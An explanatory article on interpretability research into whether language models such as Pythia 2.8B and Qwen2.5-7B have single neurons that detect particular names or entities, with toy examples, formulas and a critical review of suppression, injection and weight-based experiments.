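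Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed. Most other phrases that activated one of the neurons didn't activate all three.

A small example shows how this could work for a name. It borrows its athletes from Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a study of how a model looks up which sport someone plays. Suppose neuron A computes

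$$A = \max(0,\; s_{\text{first}} + s_{\text{last}} - 1),$$

where $s_{\text{first}}$ is 1 for "Michael" or "Tim" and 0 otherwise, and $s_{\text{last}}$ is 1 for "Jordan" or "Duncan" and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active only if both parts of the name are on its list. Neuron B works the same way for Michael Jordan and George Brett, and neuron C for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth.

| Name | A | B | C | Total |
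|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| George Brett | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No neuron in the table is specific to Michael Jordan. Neuron A even responds to "Michael Duncan", a name that wasn't meant to be on its list. But a later layer can recognise Michael Jordan by checking whether the total is above 1.5. It could still do so if any one of the three neurons were removed, since the total for Michael Jordan would fall only to 2. A researcher who ablated them one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them matters.

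Sharing also saves a lot of neurons. If each name activates three neurons and no two names share more than one, 99 neurons are enough for 1,617 names, with each neuron responding to 49 of them. This assumes that no two people share a first name or a surname, so real names would be harder to separate.

Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives theoretical support for the idea that a feed-forward layer can store many facts without a neuron for each. It describes a layer that compares its input with all the stored keys at once and returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. The matching key's value dominates the sum, and under suitable conditions the design needs as few parameters as information theory allows. But the researchers constructed this layer, so the result shows only that such storage is possible, not that trained models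 handle names this way.

### Fact Finding

*Fact Finding* is the most thorough attempt to explain name recognition neuron by neuron in a trained model. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about golf. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50%.

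The Google DeepMind team found that attention heads late in the model read an athlete's sport from the last token of the name. They simplified the problem by replacing that part of the model with a linear readout, which kept accuracy at 98%. The sport could already be read with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and the name alone was nearly enough to identify it. This broadly agreed with *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues), which had traced how information about a subject reaches the prediction.

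For athletes with two-token names, the first two layers did little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then converted this sum into a representation of the athlete's sport. With everything else removed, these layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. How their neurons did this still had to be explained.

The first hypothesis resembles the table above. Each neuron would detect several full names by itself, each name would activate several neurons, and those neurons would write all the facts the model has learned about the athlete. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed.

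Blocking the connections between the five layers made the predictions clearly worse, especially for connections from layer 2. This suggests that at least some neurons rely on the output of earlier layers, rather than working directly from the two name tokens.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The team collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated each neuron in the five layers in turn, at the token " Jordan". A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between effects on the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years. This experiment is also the study's closest test for a "Michael Jordan neuron". A single neuron with a large effect on all nine facts should have stood out, and none did. The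 experiment could have missed a neuron that supports only one or two facts, or one whose loss other neurons can make up for.

The third prediction was that the neurons that contribute most directly to the sport combine the two names themselves. To test it, the researchers measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate parts would predict:

$$\text{excess} = E[\text{Michael Jordan}] - E[\text{other first name, Jordan}] - E[\text{Michael, other surname}] + E[\text{neither}].$$

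Here $E$ is the average value. A neuron that adds up separate scores for the two parts has an excess of 0, and one whose activation is 1 on the full combination and 0 otherwise has an excess of 1. If these neurons combined the names themselves, the excess should appear only when the activation function is applied. In the median case, about 23% of it arose there, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining, though the researchers warn that the measurement involved many subjective choices.

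Their second hypothesis was *hash and lookup*. It addresses the problem with "Michael Duncan" in the table. A neuron that adds separate scores for first names and surnames can't respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Early layers might avoid this by scrambling each pair of tokens into a vector unlike that of any other pair, even one with the same surname. Later layers could then match the scrambled vectors to sports.

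The strict version of this hypothesis also failed. If the vectors were scrambled, a probe shouldn't be able to read the sport from them until the lookup begins, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Early layers also wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which scrambling alone wouldn't do. A weaker version survived, because most layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the simple additive structure of their inputs. The researchers think there is some truth in it but found it very hard to prove or disprove.

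One neuron did have a fairly clear role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplified information that earlier layers had written. It was also active on " goal" in "football goalkeeping" and on "External" in "External Links", so even calling it a "baseball neuron" is a simplification. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly found that neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athletes responded to words about the sport in general, and that the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

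After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues had not found an understandable explanation of how the neurons recognise a name, and they suspect there may not be one. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict which sport George Brett plays, so the model has to memorise each case, and nothing in training favours intermediate steps that a person could understand. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table that turns a name into a vector, and studying what the vector represents instead of how the neurons produce it.

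Language models may still contain name neurons despite this failure. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and the study used only 1,500 facts of a single type to work out what they do. Its tests also focused on neurons that help to recall facts about athletes, so they could have missed a neuron that responds to one athlete's name but does something else with it. No later study seems to have repeated these tests on people's names in a current model.

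## Is there a neuron for a person or place, whatever the spelling?

Yona and colleagues think there is, at least in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B. They found single neurons that strongly affect what the model can recall about one person or place. For three entities, they also found the same neuron under different spellings, as an acronym or in other languages. The evidence that these neurons affect recall is fairly good, but the evidence that they respond to the entity itself rather than to the tokens of its name is weaker, and some of the results suggest they don't.

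### Grandmother cells

The question comes from neuroscience, where a *grandmother cell* is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that one or a few "gnostic neurons" determine whether someone is thinking of his boss, his wife or his grandmother, according to Scientific American's *One Person, One Neuron?*. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts that two years later Jerome Lettvin mocked the idea in a lecture at MIT, with a story about a surgeon who erases a patient's memory of his mother by removing the cell for her. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Christof Koch, Itzhak Fried and others described somewhat similar cells in the human brain. One responded to various photos of Jennifer Aniston but not to other actresses, and another responded both to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. Later examples also responded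 to a name spoken by a computer, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. The brain probably has more than one of these *concept cells* per person. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* suggests that each concept may have a set of neurons, and in its version of Lettvin's story the surgeon removes several thousand cells.

Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people, places and films with a Wikipedia article, so it can't have a separate neuron for each. It could still have entity cells for famous names, and nearly all the names that Yona and colleagues tested are famous.

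### How the search worked

Yona and colleagues took 200 entities from PopQA, a public dataset of short factual questions. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. The researchers put each name into prompts such as *The reputation of Barack Obama* and recorded how active every neuron was at the last token of the name.

They also needed to know what is normal for each neuron, so they ran 399 generic statements, such as *The Eiffel Tower is located in*. This gave each neuron a mean activation $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. An activation $a$ on the entity's name then becomes a number of standard deviations above or below normal, and the *stability score* combines these numbers across the entity's prompts:

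$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

Both denominators also include a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity. Squaring the mean makes strongly negative activations count as much as positive ones, which suits a model with gated neurons like Qwen.

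The score is higher for a neuron that responds strongly and by a similar amount each time. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so the standard deviation is half the gap between the neuron's two responses. Three invented neurons show how this affects the score.

| Neuron | $z$ on prompt 1 | $z$ on prompt 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 22 | 21 | 1 | 441 |
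| Q | 30 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 160 |
| R | 5.00 | 5.02 | 5.01 | 0.01 | 2,510 |

P ranks above Q because it is steadier, as intended. But R ranks above both, despite a much weaker response, only because its two values are nearly equal. Among half a million neurons, some will have two values this close by chance. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an entity unstable.

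Chance doesn't seem to explain most of their results, though. When they repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model further trained to follow instructions, the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities. A chance difference in the second decimal place would be unlikely to remain after that training so often.

A more serious limitation is that the score doesn't compare a neuron's response to one entity with its response to others. If a neuron responded equally to every US president, it would score as highly for Obama as a neuron that responded only to him. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, proposes measuring a neuron's selectivity for a concept as well as the strength of its response. In the work on Qwen, any evidence of selectivity has to come from later experiments.

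In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5, out of 28. This fits the evidence that models assemble names early, but the score probably favours early layers. *The reputation of Barack Obama* and *The age of Barack Obama* differ by one word. In the first few layers, little information about that word has reached " Obama", so a neuron's activation there should barely change, and a small change means a high score. But scoring neurons this way doesn't always lead to such early layers, since the same procedure found neurons spread more widely and deeper in models from other families.

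### Suppressing the Obama cell

The candidate for Barack Obama is neuron 10941 in layer 2. To test whether Qwen's recall about Obama depends on it, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 (no change) to −3. At −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump was still 0.996.

This effect is large and specific. A multiplier of 0 would remove the neuron's contribution, but a multiplier of −3 adds three times its usual vector in the opposite direction, so the total change is four times the normal contribution. A change that large could make recall collapse even if Qwen would still recall well without the neuron.

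The invented neurons A, B and C from the discussion of shared work show how this test can mislead. Each had an activation of 1 on "Michael Jordan", and the total had to be above 1.5, so the model could lose any one of them and still recognise him. Multiplying A's activation by −3 makes the total −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so the model no longer recognises him. It still recognises George Brett, because his name doesn't activate A. A therefore looks like a Michael Jordan cell, although it responds just as strongly to Tim Duncan. The mistake would show only if the test included someone else on A's list.

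Trump is also a fairly weak comparison. The experiment multiplies the neuron's activation, so if the activation is close to zero on " Trump", even a multiplier of −3 changes almost nothing. The result is good evidence that neuron 10941 matters much more on "Obama" than on "Trump". It's weaker evidence that recall about Obama depends on this neuron's direction in particular, since adding a random vector of the same size at " Obama" might also impair recall.

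These points may help explain why Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* found no neuron with a large effect on all nine of its facts about Michael Jordan. It used a different model, Pythia 2.8B, so the two results don't have to agree. Reversing a neuron is also a much harsher test than removing its contribution.

Yona and colleagues then ran the suppression test on all 200 candidates. They called a neuron trustworthy if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without destabilising the model, and if it passed some further automatic checks, including being in an early layer. In all, 131 neurons passed. The pass rate was lowest for people, at 26 of 48, compared with 56 of 82 for places, four of six for organisations and 45 of 64 for other entities. The candidates for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali all failed.

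Candidates in layer 0 did especially badly. At least 16 entities had their top neuron there, and all 16 of those neurons failed. Many of these names end in a token that is uninformative by itself, as in *Doctor Who*, *Inside Out*, "James VI and I" and "Brussels Capital Region". A neuron in layer 0 comes after only one layer of attention, so it may have been responding to "Who" or "Region" wherever they occur. Such a neuron would be stable across the two prompts but of little use for recalling facts about the entity.

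### Activating a cell without the name

The injection experiment is more impressive. Yona and colleagues took questions that mention an entity and replaced its name with the letter X, as in *Who is the spouse of X?* At X, in the layer that contains the entity's cell, they set the neurons to their average values across entities. This gives the model a generic entity with no particular identity. They then changed the activation of one neuron, the entity's cell, to

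$$a = m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average over entities, $v$ is its usual value on this entity and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If $m$ is 0.1 and $v$ is 3.1, a strength of 1 restores the usual 3.1, and a strength of 8 gives 24.1. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 for each entity and kept the one that worked best.

The researchers tested the 131 trustworthy cells with two questions for each entity. A question counted as passed if any of five candidate answers was right (*pass@5*). Qwen passed 109 of the 262 questions when the name was present, so the researchers measured injection on those 109. With the average values alone, Qwen passed two questions (1.8%). Adding the correct cell raised this to 69 (63.3%), while adding another entity's cell left it at two.

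The low figure for the wrong cells matters most, because it rules out the idea that any strong push at X helps the model guess, so different cells must carry different information. One neuron seems to work nearly as well as several. Of the 79 entities with at least one question in the test, 41 passed with the single best neuron and 42 with the top five.

But the 41 of 79 figure covers only the entities that remained after two rounds of selection. The search began with 200 entities. Of these, 69 were excluded because their neurons failed the suppression checks, and 52 because Qwen didn't know the answers. It would be unfair to count the 52 against the neurons, but we don't know how injection would have worked for the 69.

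Choosing the best strength for each entity also inflates the result, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. They call testing a fixed strength for all entities an important next step. At the top of the range, the neuron in the example above would have an activation of about 600, probably far beyond anything it reaches in ordinary text. An injection that works at 200 but not at 1 shows that the neuron's direction can lead the model to facts about the entity, but not that the neuron has this effect at its normal strength.

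High injection strengths also bring back the problem with neuron A. Setting A to 8 takes the total for Michael Jordan above 1.5 without any contribution from B or C. If the model recognises Tim Duncan from A and two other neurons, his total rises just as much. A measure that accepts any of five answers could then count the same injection as a success for both men. A better control would use the cells of very similar entities, such as Barcelona's cell for a question about Madrid.

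Scoring mostly used the first token of the answer, which is lenient in some cases. An answer beginning with " New" would count as correct for New York even if the model was about to write "New Jersey". Yona and colleagues also mention *lexical priming*, the possibility that the injection makes words associated with the entity more likely whatever the question. If the Obama cell simply promotes " Michelle", " Hawaii" and " Democratic" together, " Michelle" might be among the top five answers to a question about his birthplace. Checking the wrong answers as well as the right ones would show whether the model is using the question.

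### Misspellings, acronyms and other languages

The evidence that a neuron responds to the person or place rather than the spelling consists of three tests, each on one entity. In each test, Yona and colleagues changed how the name was written, repeated the search with the same prompts, and checked whether the same neuron ranked first.

For "Barack Obama", most variants in spelling and phrasing led back to neuron 10941 in layer 2. This is the weakest of the three examples, because a neuron that only detects the token " Obama" would give the same result for any variant that keeps the surname intact, such as "Barak Obama".

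"FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" both led to neuron 11955 in layer 2. The two names share no words, so a detector for one token sequence couldn't respond to both. However, the large suppression and injection tests don't cover this neuron, because the FBI isn't among the 200 entities.

The strongest result is for Paris. Neuron 231 in layer 1 ranked first for the city's name in several languages and scripts, and it passed the suppression checks. It seems surprising that a neuron so early in the model could connect these names. The embeddings for "Paris" in different scripts may already point in similar directions because the words occur in similar contexts, which would leave little translation for the neuron to perform. Human brains seem to work differently. According to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*, researchers found no sign in brain recordings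 of reliance on one-to-one translation cells, and concluded that meaning across languages depends on large populations of neurons.

All three tests vary the name and keep the entity the same. An entity detector must also not respond when the same name refers to something else. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues treat these as separate problems, *variability* and *ambiguity*. They measured how well whole vectors inside five language models group mentions of one entity together and keep mentions of different entities apart. The models did well overall, so those vectors do seem to contain the information needed to tell entities apart, but this doesn't show whether any single neuron uses it.

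Sakata and colleagues also warn that if a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, data that leaves one of them out can't reveal it. This applies to the Obama cell, neuron 10941, because Michelle Obama isn't among the 200 entities that Yona and colleagues used. The neuron might respond just as strongly to her, or to the Japanese town of Obama, and the published results would look the same. For neuron 231, "Paris Hilton" and "Paris, Texas" would be harder tests than the French capital's name in another alphabet.

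An entity detector should ideally also respond to descriptions and pronouns. *Concept cells and pronouns* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which cells in the human hippocampus that had responded to a noun became active again when the participant read a pronoun referring to it. Nobody seems to have checked whether the Obama neuron becomes active on "he" or "the 44th president". This would be a hard test for a neuron in layer 2, because the model may not yet have linked those words to Obama.

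### Names that share a neuron

Yona and colleagues published the top neuron for each of the 200 entities, and at least three pairs share the same one. The table lists these pairs and two others that might be expected to share a neuron but don't.

| Entity | Layer | Neuron | Passed the suppression checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 7726 | yes |
| Empire of Japan | 1 | 7726 | yes |
| Madrid | 2 | 10473 | yes |
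| Atlético de Madrid | 2 | 10473 | yes |
| Troy | 2 | 17460 | yes |
| Helen of Troy | 2 | 17460 | no |
| Mexico | 1 | 977 | no |
| New Mexico | 4 | 10866 | yes |
| Jesus | 1 | 8526 | yes |
| Jesus in Islam | 1 | 5588 | yes |

The city of Madrid and the football club are different things, as are Troy and Helen of Troy, but the names in each pair end in the same word. Yona and colleagues measured activation at the last token, so a neuron that detects the token " Madrid" would come up for both the city and the club. This is an inference from the list, and nobody has tested it directly.

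The prompts may have made sharing more likely. They all have the form *The reputation of...*, so the prompts for Japan and the Empire of Japan both end in "of Japan", and those for Troy and Helen of Troy both end in "of Troy". In early layers, where little information from earlier tokens has reached the last token, the two prompts in each pair would look nearly identical at that token.

Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word but have different top neurons, so a last-token detector can't explain every cell. The prompts differ one token earlier ("of Mexico" and "New Mexico"), so New Mexico's neuron could be an entity detector for the state or a token detector for the sequence "New Mexico". The two entries for Jesus fit the token explanation better, because they refer to the same figure but have different neurons, and one of the names ends in "Islam".

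An entity detector could produce some of the sharing too. "Helen of Troy" mentions Troy, so a neuron for the ancient city might reasonably be active on the last token. Calling it Helen's cell would then be a mistake, and the suppression checks support this, since the neuron failed them for Helen and passed them for Troy. Atlético de Madrid is harder to explain this way. Its cell passed, so suppressing a neuron that also responds to the city's name damaged recall about the club. Qwen probably uses " Madrid" to identify the club, much as it would use " Jordan" to identify Michael Jordan. A neuron can therefore pass the suppression checks for an entity by detecting one part of its name.

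Some of the film and television titles suggest the same thing. *Cars*, *Up*, *Friends*, *Rent* and *Frozen* all have cells that passed. But little besides the capital letter in *The reputation of Cars* indicates a film, so the neuron that came first may well respond to the word "Cars" in general. Suppressing it would still make it harder for Qwen to name the film's director, because the model would lose information about the title.

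Neuron 10473 also writes in the same direction for the city and the club, so other neurons probably have to help distinguish them. Yona and colleagues accept that a search for single neurons may miss codes that involve several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of such codes, in which small sets of neurons carry out steps like getting from a city to its state.

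### Six other models

Yona and colleagues repeated the work on six more models, and the results were clearly weaker in five of them. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where 123 neurons passed the suppression checks and Obama had the same neuron as in Qwen2.5-7B. But this model was made by further training Qwen2.5-7B, so the result mainly shows that the extra training preserved these neurons.

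Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, also had most of its candidate cells in early layers. After the suppression checks and the requirement that the model know the answer, 42 entities remained. Injecting the correct cell still worked better than the controls, but less consistently. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the researchers also reported one between London and Paris, which gave a cleaner result. They are open about this choice, but a pair chosen for its cleaner result can't show how reliable the effect is in general.

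The remaining four models come from other families. The table's last column shows how often a variant of a name led to the same top neuron, with ten attempts each for spelling variants, acronyms and other languages.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, passed injection | Same neuron for a variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
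| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

These figures use the top five neurons for each entity and a different standard for success. The probability of the right answer had to reach at least 30% of its value with the name present, and to exceed its values without an injection and with the wrong cell by a small margin. In Qwen2.5-7B, 75 of the 131 trustworthy cells passed. OLMo's trustworthy cells passed at a slightly higher rate, but there were far fewer of them, and suppressing them also affected recall about the comparison entity. In Llama and Mistral, only five of the 200 entities passed both tests.

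The rates in the last column cast doubt on the claim that a model has a neuron for a person or place, whatever the spelling. If a model had such a neuron for Paris, the search should usually find it under each spelling. In these four models, the search found a different top neuron at least half the time when the spelling changed. The neurons may respond only to particular spellings, or the score may be too unstable to pick the same neuron twice when several respond to the name.

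It isn't clear why Qwen2.5 is different. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages and topics in its training data may be responsible, and that models may organise knowledge about entities differently. The type of neuron is unlikely to be the reason, because all seven models have gated neurons. No other research group seems to have repeated the search yet, so the best evidence for entity cells comes from one model and one team.

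### Related names and the entity's own name

When researchers activate the Obama cell at X in *Who is the spouse of X?*, the model has to produce " Michelle" a few tokens later, so the cell must affect that name indirectly. Yona and colleagues describe an *entity vocabulary*, in which a neuron points the model towards an entity and many other components supply the facts.

Many answers to such questions are names, such as those of a spouse, a director or a capital city. So the experiment is evidence that a neuron that responds to one name can help the model predict another, but not that it helps predict the name it responds to. The Obama cell could support Qwen's recall of every fact about Obama without making " Obama" any more likely as the next token.

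Yona and colleagues also tried to change one fact about Obama, again their only case, without changing others. They inserted a vector at the last token of his name, in the layer that contains his cell, and adjusted it step by step so that the model would give a different name for his wife, while penalising changes to six other facts, including his birthplace, his vice president and the name of his younger daughter. This tests the location more than the neuron, because the vector doesn't have to point in the same direction as the Obama cell's output.

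There is evidence that a model can produce an entity's name from its internal representation, but it concerns whole vectors rather than individual neurons. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) took the vector at the last token of a name and used a single learned vector to prompt the model to write the name out. The last-token vector from the middle layers was enough to recover the full name if the name was frequent in the training data, but not if it was rarer. The models could still copy rarer names almost perfectly when they appeared in the context.

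The same idea could be used to test a single neuron. Researchers could activate only the Obama neuron at X, as before, and ask Qwen to repeat X instead of naming X's spouse. If Qwen wrote "Barack Obama", the neuron would carry enough information to produce the name as well as the facts. If it wrote "Michelle" or "president", the neuron would look more like a pointer to things associated with Obama.

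## What does a neuron that detects a name add to the next-token prediction?

In the cases researchers have examined, a neuron that is active on a name usually raises the logits of tokens that tend to follow that name, and often lowers the logit of the name itself. In early layers, most of a neuron's influence is probably indirect, so its effect can be hard to predict from its weights. Nobody seems to have tested single neurons on the most obvious case, completing " Barack" with " Obama".

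### How much one neuron can change a probability

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on " Barack", and the dot product of its write vector and the output vector for " Obama" is 0.8. Its direct effect is then to add 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit of " Obama". Let $p$ be the probability of " Obama" without the neuron and $\Delta$ the amount the neuron adds. If no other logit changes, the new probability is

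$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\Delta}}.$$

The neuron multiplies the odds of " Obama" by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. How much this changes the probability depends on what the probability was before.

| Probability of " Obama" without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.995 |

After *The crowd cheered for Barack*, a model without the neuron is probably still near the bottom of this table, because its embeddings alone can store that " Obama" follows " Barack". Removing the neuron would then hardly change the prediction, even though the neuron's direct effect is large.

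The other logits won't stay the same either, because the write vector also matches other tokens to some degree. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) shows the effect of this in a task where GPT-2 has to complete a span of years with a later year. No single neuron could favour the right years for every starting year, but the top ten neurons in one layer partly did so together. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) similarly found that groups of neurons predicted an "-ing" ending better than any one of them.

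For the " Barack" neuron, suppose " Hussein" starts at 0.05 and also gains 2.4. The probability of " Obama" rises from 0.10 to 0.44 instead of 0.55, and " Obama" is still twice as likely as " Hussein". Some other part of the model would have to change their relative probability.

### What the final normalisation changes

Before a model compares the stream with the output vectors, it rescales the stream. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, includes this step in the formula for the direct effect on a token $t$:

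$$\text{direct effect on } t = a\; w_{\text{out}} \cdot \frac{g \odot (u_t - \bar{u})}{\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the final stream, $g$ holds one learned multiplier for each dimension, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula subtracts $\bar{u}$, the average output vector, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

The 0.8 in the example stands for everything after $a$ in this formula. It could come from a raw match of 16 and a $\rho$ of 20. In a text where $\rho$ is 40, the same activation would add only 1.2 to the logit and multiply the odds by 3.3. The same activation can therefore have a different direct effect depending on what the rest of the model has written.

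Removing a neuron to check the calculation also changes $\rho$. Oskin notes that removing components (single neurons or single channels of an attention head) usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which inflates all the logits. In GPT-2 this distortion was large enough that removing the components that supported a token seemed to raise its logit. He therefore prefers to measure the *margin*, the gap between the token's logit and its strongest competitor's.

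When components are removed, the rest of the model also partly compensates. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 small, then removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct effects on the predicted token. The token's logit fell only 42% to 50% as much as the formula predicts. If the same held for a single neuron, removing one with a direct effect of 2.4 would lower the logit of " Obama" by only about 1.1.

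Direct effects are still informative. When he removed components one at a time, the resulting drop in the prediction correlated at 0.60 with the share the formula had assigned to each component. Removing a component with a share under 5% lowered the prediction by about a third of a logit, and removing one with a share above 15% lowered it by more than two logits. A neuron that adds 2.4 would therefore probably be among the strongest for that prediction. These figures come from one small model in a very recent paper, so they may not hold for larger models.

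### Reading a neuron from its weights

Some of this arithmetic doesn't require running the model on any text. OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), the code and data behind its descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, defines two weights for every pair of a neuron and a token:

$$\text{input weight} = e_t \cdot (g_{\ell} \odot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output weight} = w_{\text{out}} \cdot (g_{f} \odot e_t).$$

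Here $e_t$ is the token's embedding, which GPT-2 also uses as its output vector. The multipliers $g_\ell$ come from the normalisation before the neuron's layer, and $g_f$ from the final normalisation. Neither formula divides by the size of the residual stream, so the weights can rank tokens but don't give an effect in logits. OpenAI also defines a connection strength between two neurons by replacing $e_t$ in the input weight with the earlier neuron's write vector. This measures one step of an indirect effect.

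A neuron that completes Obama's name should have a large input weight for " Barack" and a large output weight for " Obama". For each neuron of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI has published the tokens with the largest weights and the tokens with the highest average activations. Anyone could search these lists for first names paired with surnames, but no one seems to have published such a search.

The input weights may mislead such a search, because using them this way assumes that the neuron reads the bare embedding. By the middle of a model, the stream at " Barack" has changed a lot. Oskin tested how well a neuron's input weights identify the eight tokens that activate it most, out of 512 common ones. Matching the weights against the model's vocabulary vectors found about 7% of them, compared with 1.6% by chance. When he replaced each vocabulary vector with the average stream for that token at the neuron's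 own layer, the share rose to about 59%. Few names are among the 512 most common tokens, so the figures might differ for names.

### Does a neuron write back what it reads?

A neuron that detects " Barack" could add or subtract the direction it detected. It could also write in the direction of " Obama", or in a direction that matches no token and affects the prediction only through later layers. It could do several of these at once, since a write vector can combine different directions.

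Gerstner and Schütze measured how often neurons strengthen or remove what they detect. They used 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked only at the weights. Their measure is the cosine similarity between a read vector and the write vector:

$$\cos(w_{\text{in}}, w_{\text{out}}) = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}.$$

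A value of −1 means the two vectors are opposite, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze also computed the cosine between the gate vector and the write vector, but ignored its sign, which has no meaning by itself. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to the cosines gives six classes. The counts are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons.

| Cosine of input and write vectors | Write vector also resembles the gate vector | Write vector doesn't resemble the gate vector |
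|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment: 260 | Conditional enrichment: 122,347 |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion: 847 | Conditional depletion: 12,483 |
| In between | Proportional change: 23,942 | Orthogonal output: 192,377 |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate might respond to people's names in general and the input vector to Obama in particular. When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the Obama direction if it is present, and pushes the stream further from Obama if the stream already points away. A conditional depletion neuron pushes the opposite way in both cases. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and its input score determines how much it writes and with which sign. An orthogonal output neuron writes something that resembles neither of its read vectors. A neuron that reads " Barack" and writes " Obama" might be of this type.

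In all 12 models, the typical cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11 of 28, wrote along a direction they read. Over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The few such neurons in the last layers were more often depletion or proportional change neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add information related to what the model has recognised, and that the late ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They hadn't yet tested this by removing neurons.

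The cutoff of 0.5 is loose. Two vectors in a stream with thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to match that closely by chance, but at a cosine of 0.5 only a quarter of the write vector's squared length lies along the read vector, so most of what the neuron writes is something else. Cosines close to 1 were rare, which fits the suggestion that these neurons mainly add related information, such as Dublin when they detect Ireland.

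Qwen2.5-7B has the most convincing entity cells. The published results don't include which class the Obama cell belongs to, but this would be easy to find out because the calculation takes under a minute per model.

### Why strengthening a name doesn't predict it again

A neuron that strengthens a model's representation of "Obama" does not necessarily make the model more likely to say "Obama", because the model has two different directions connected with the name. One is present in the residual stream when the model has just read " Obama". The other is the output vector, which makes " Obama" more likely to come next. A neuron can add to the first direction without adding to the second.

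In a toy model with three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) means that the model has just read " Obama", (0, 1, 0) is the output vector for " Obama", and (0, 0, 1) is the output vector for " said". Suppose a neuron has the read vector (1, 0, 0) and the write vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.8, so the neuron clearly strengthens what it detects. With an activation of 3, it adds 1.8 to the logit of " said" and nothing to the logit of " Obama".

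In a real model the two directions can overlap at the start, especially if the model uses the same vectors for input and output. Oskin found that in his 12-layer model, the stream's match with the current token's output vector started at 0.45 and disappeared within one layer. The token the model was going to predict became visible only at layer 8. Most name neurons therefore act after the model has stopped representing "this token is Obama" in a way that would also predict " Obama".

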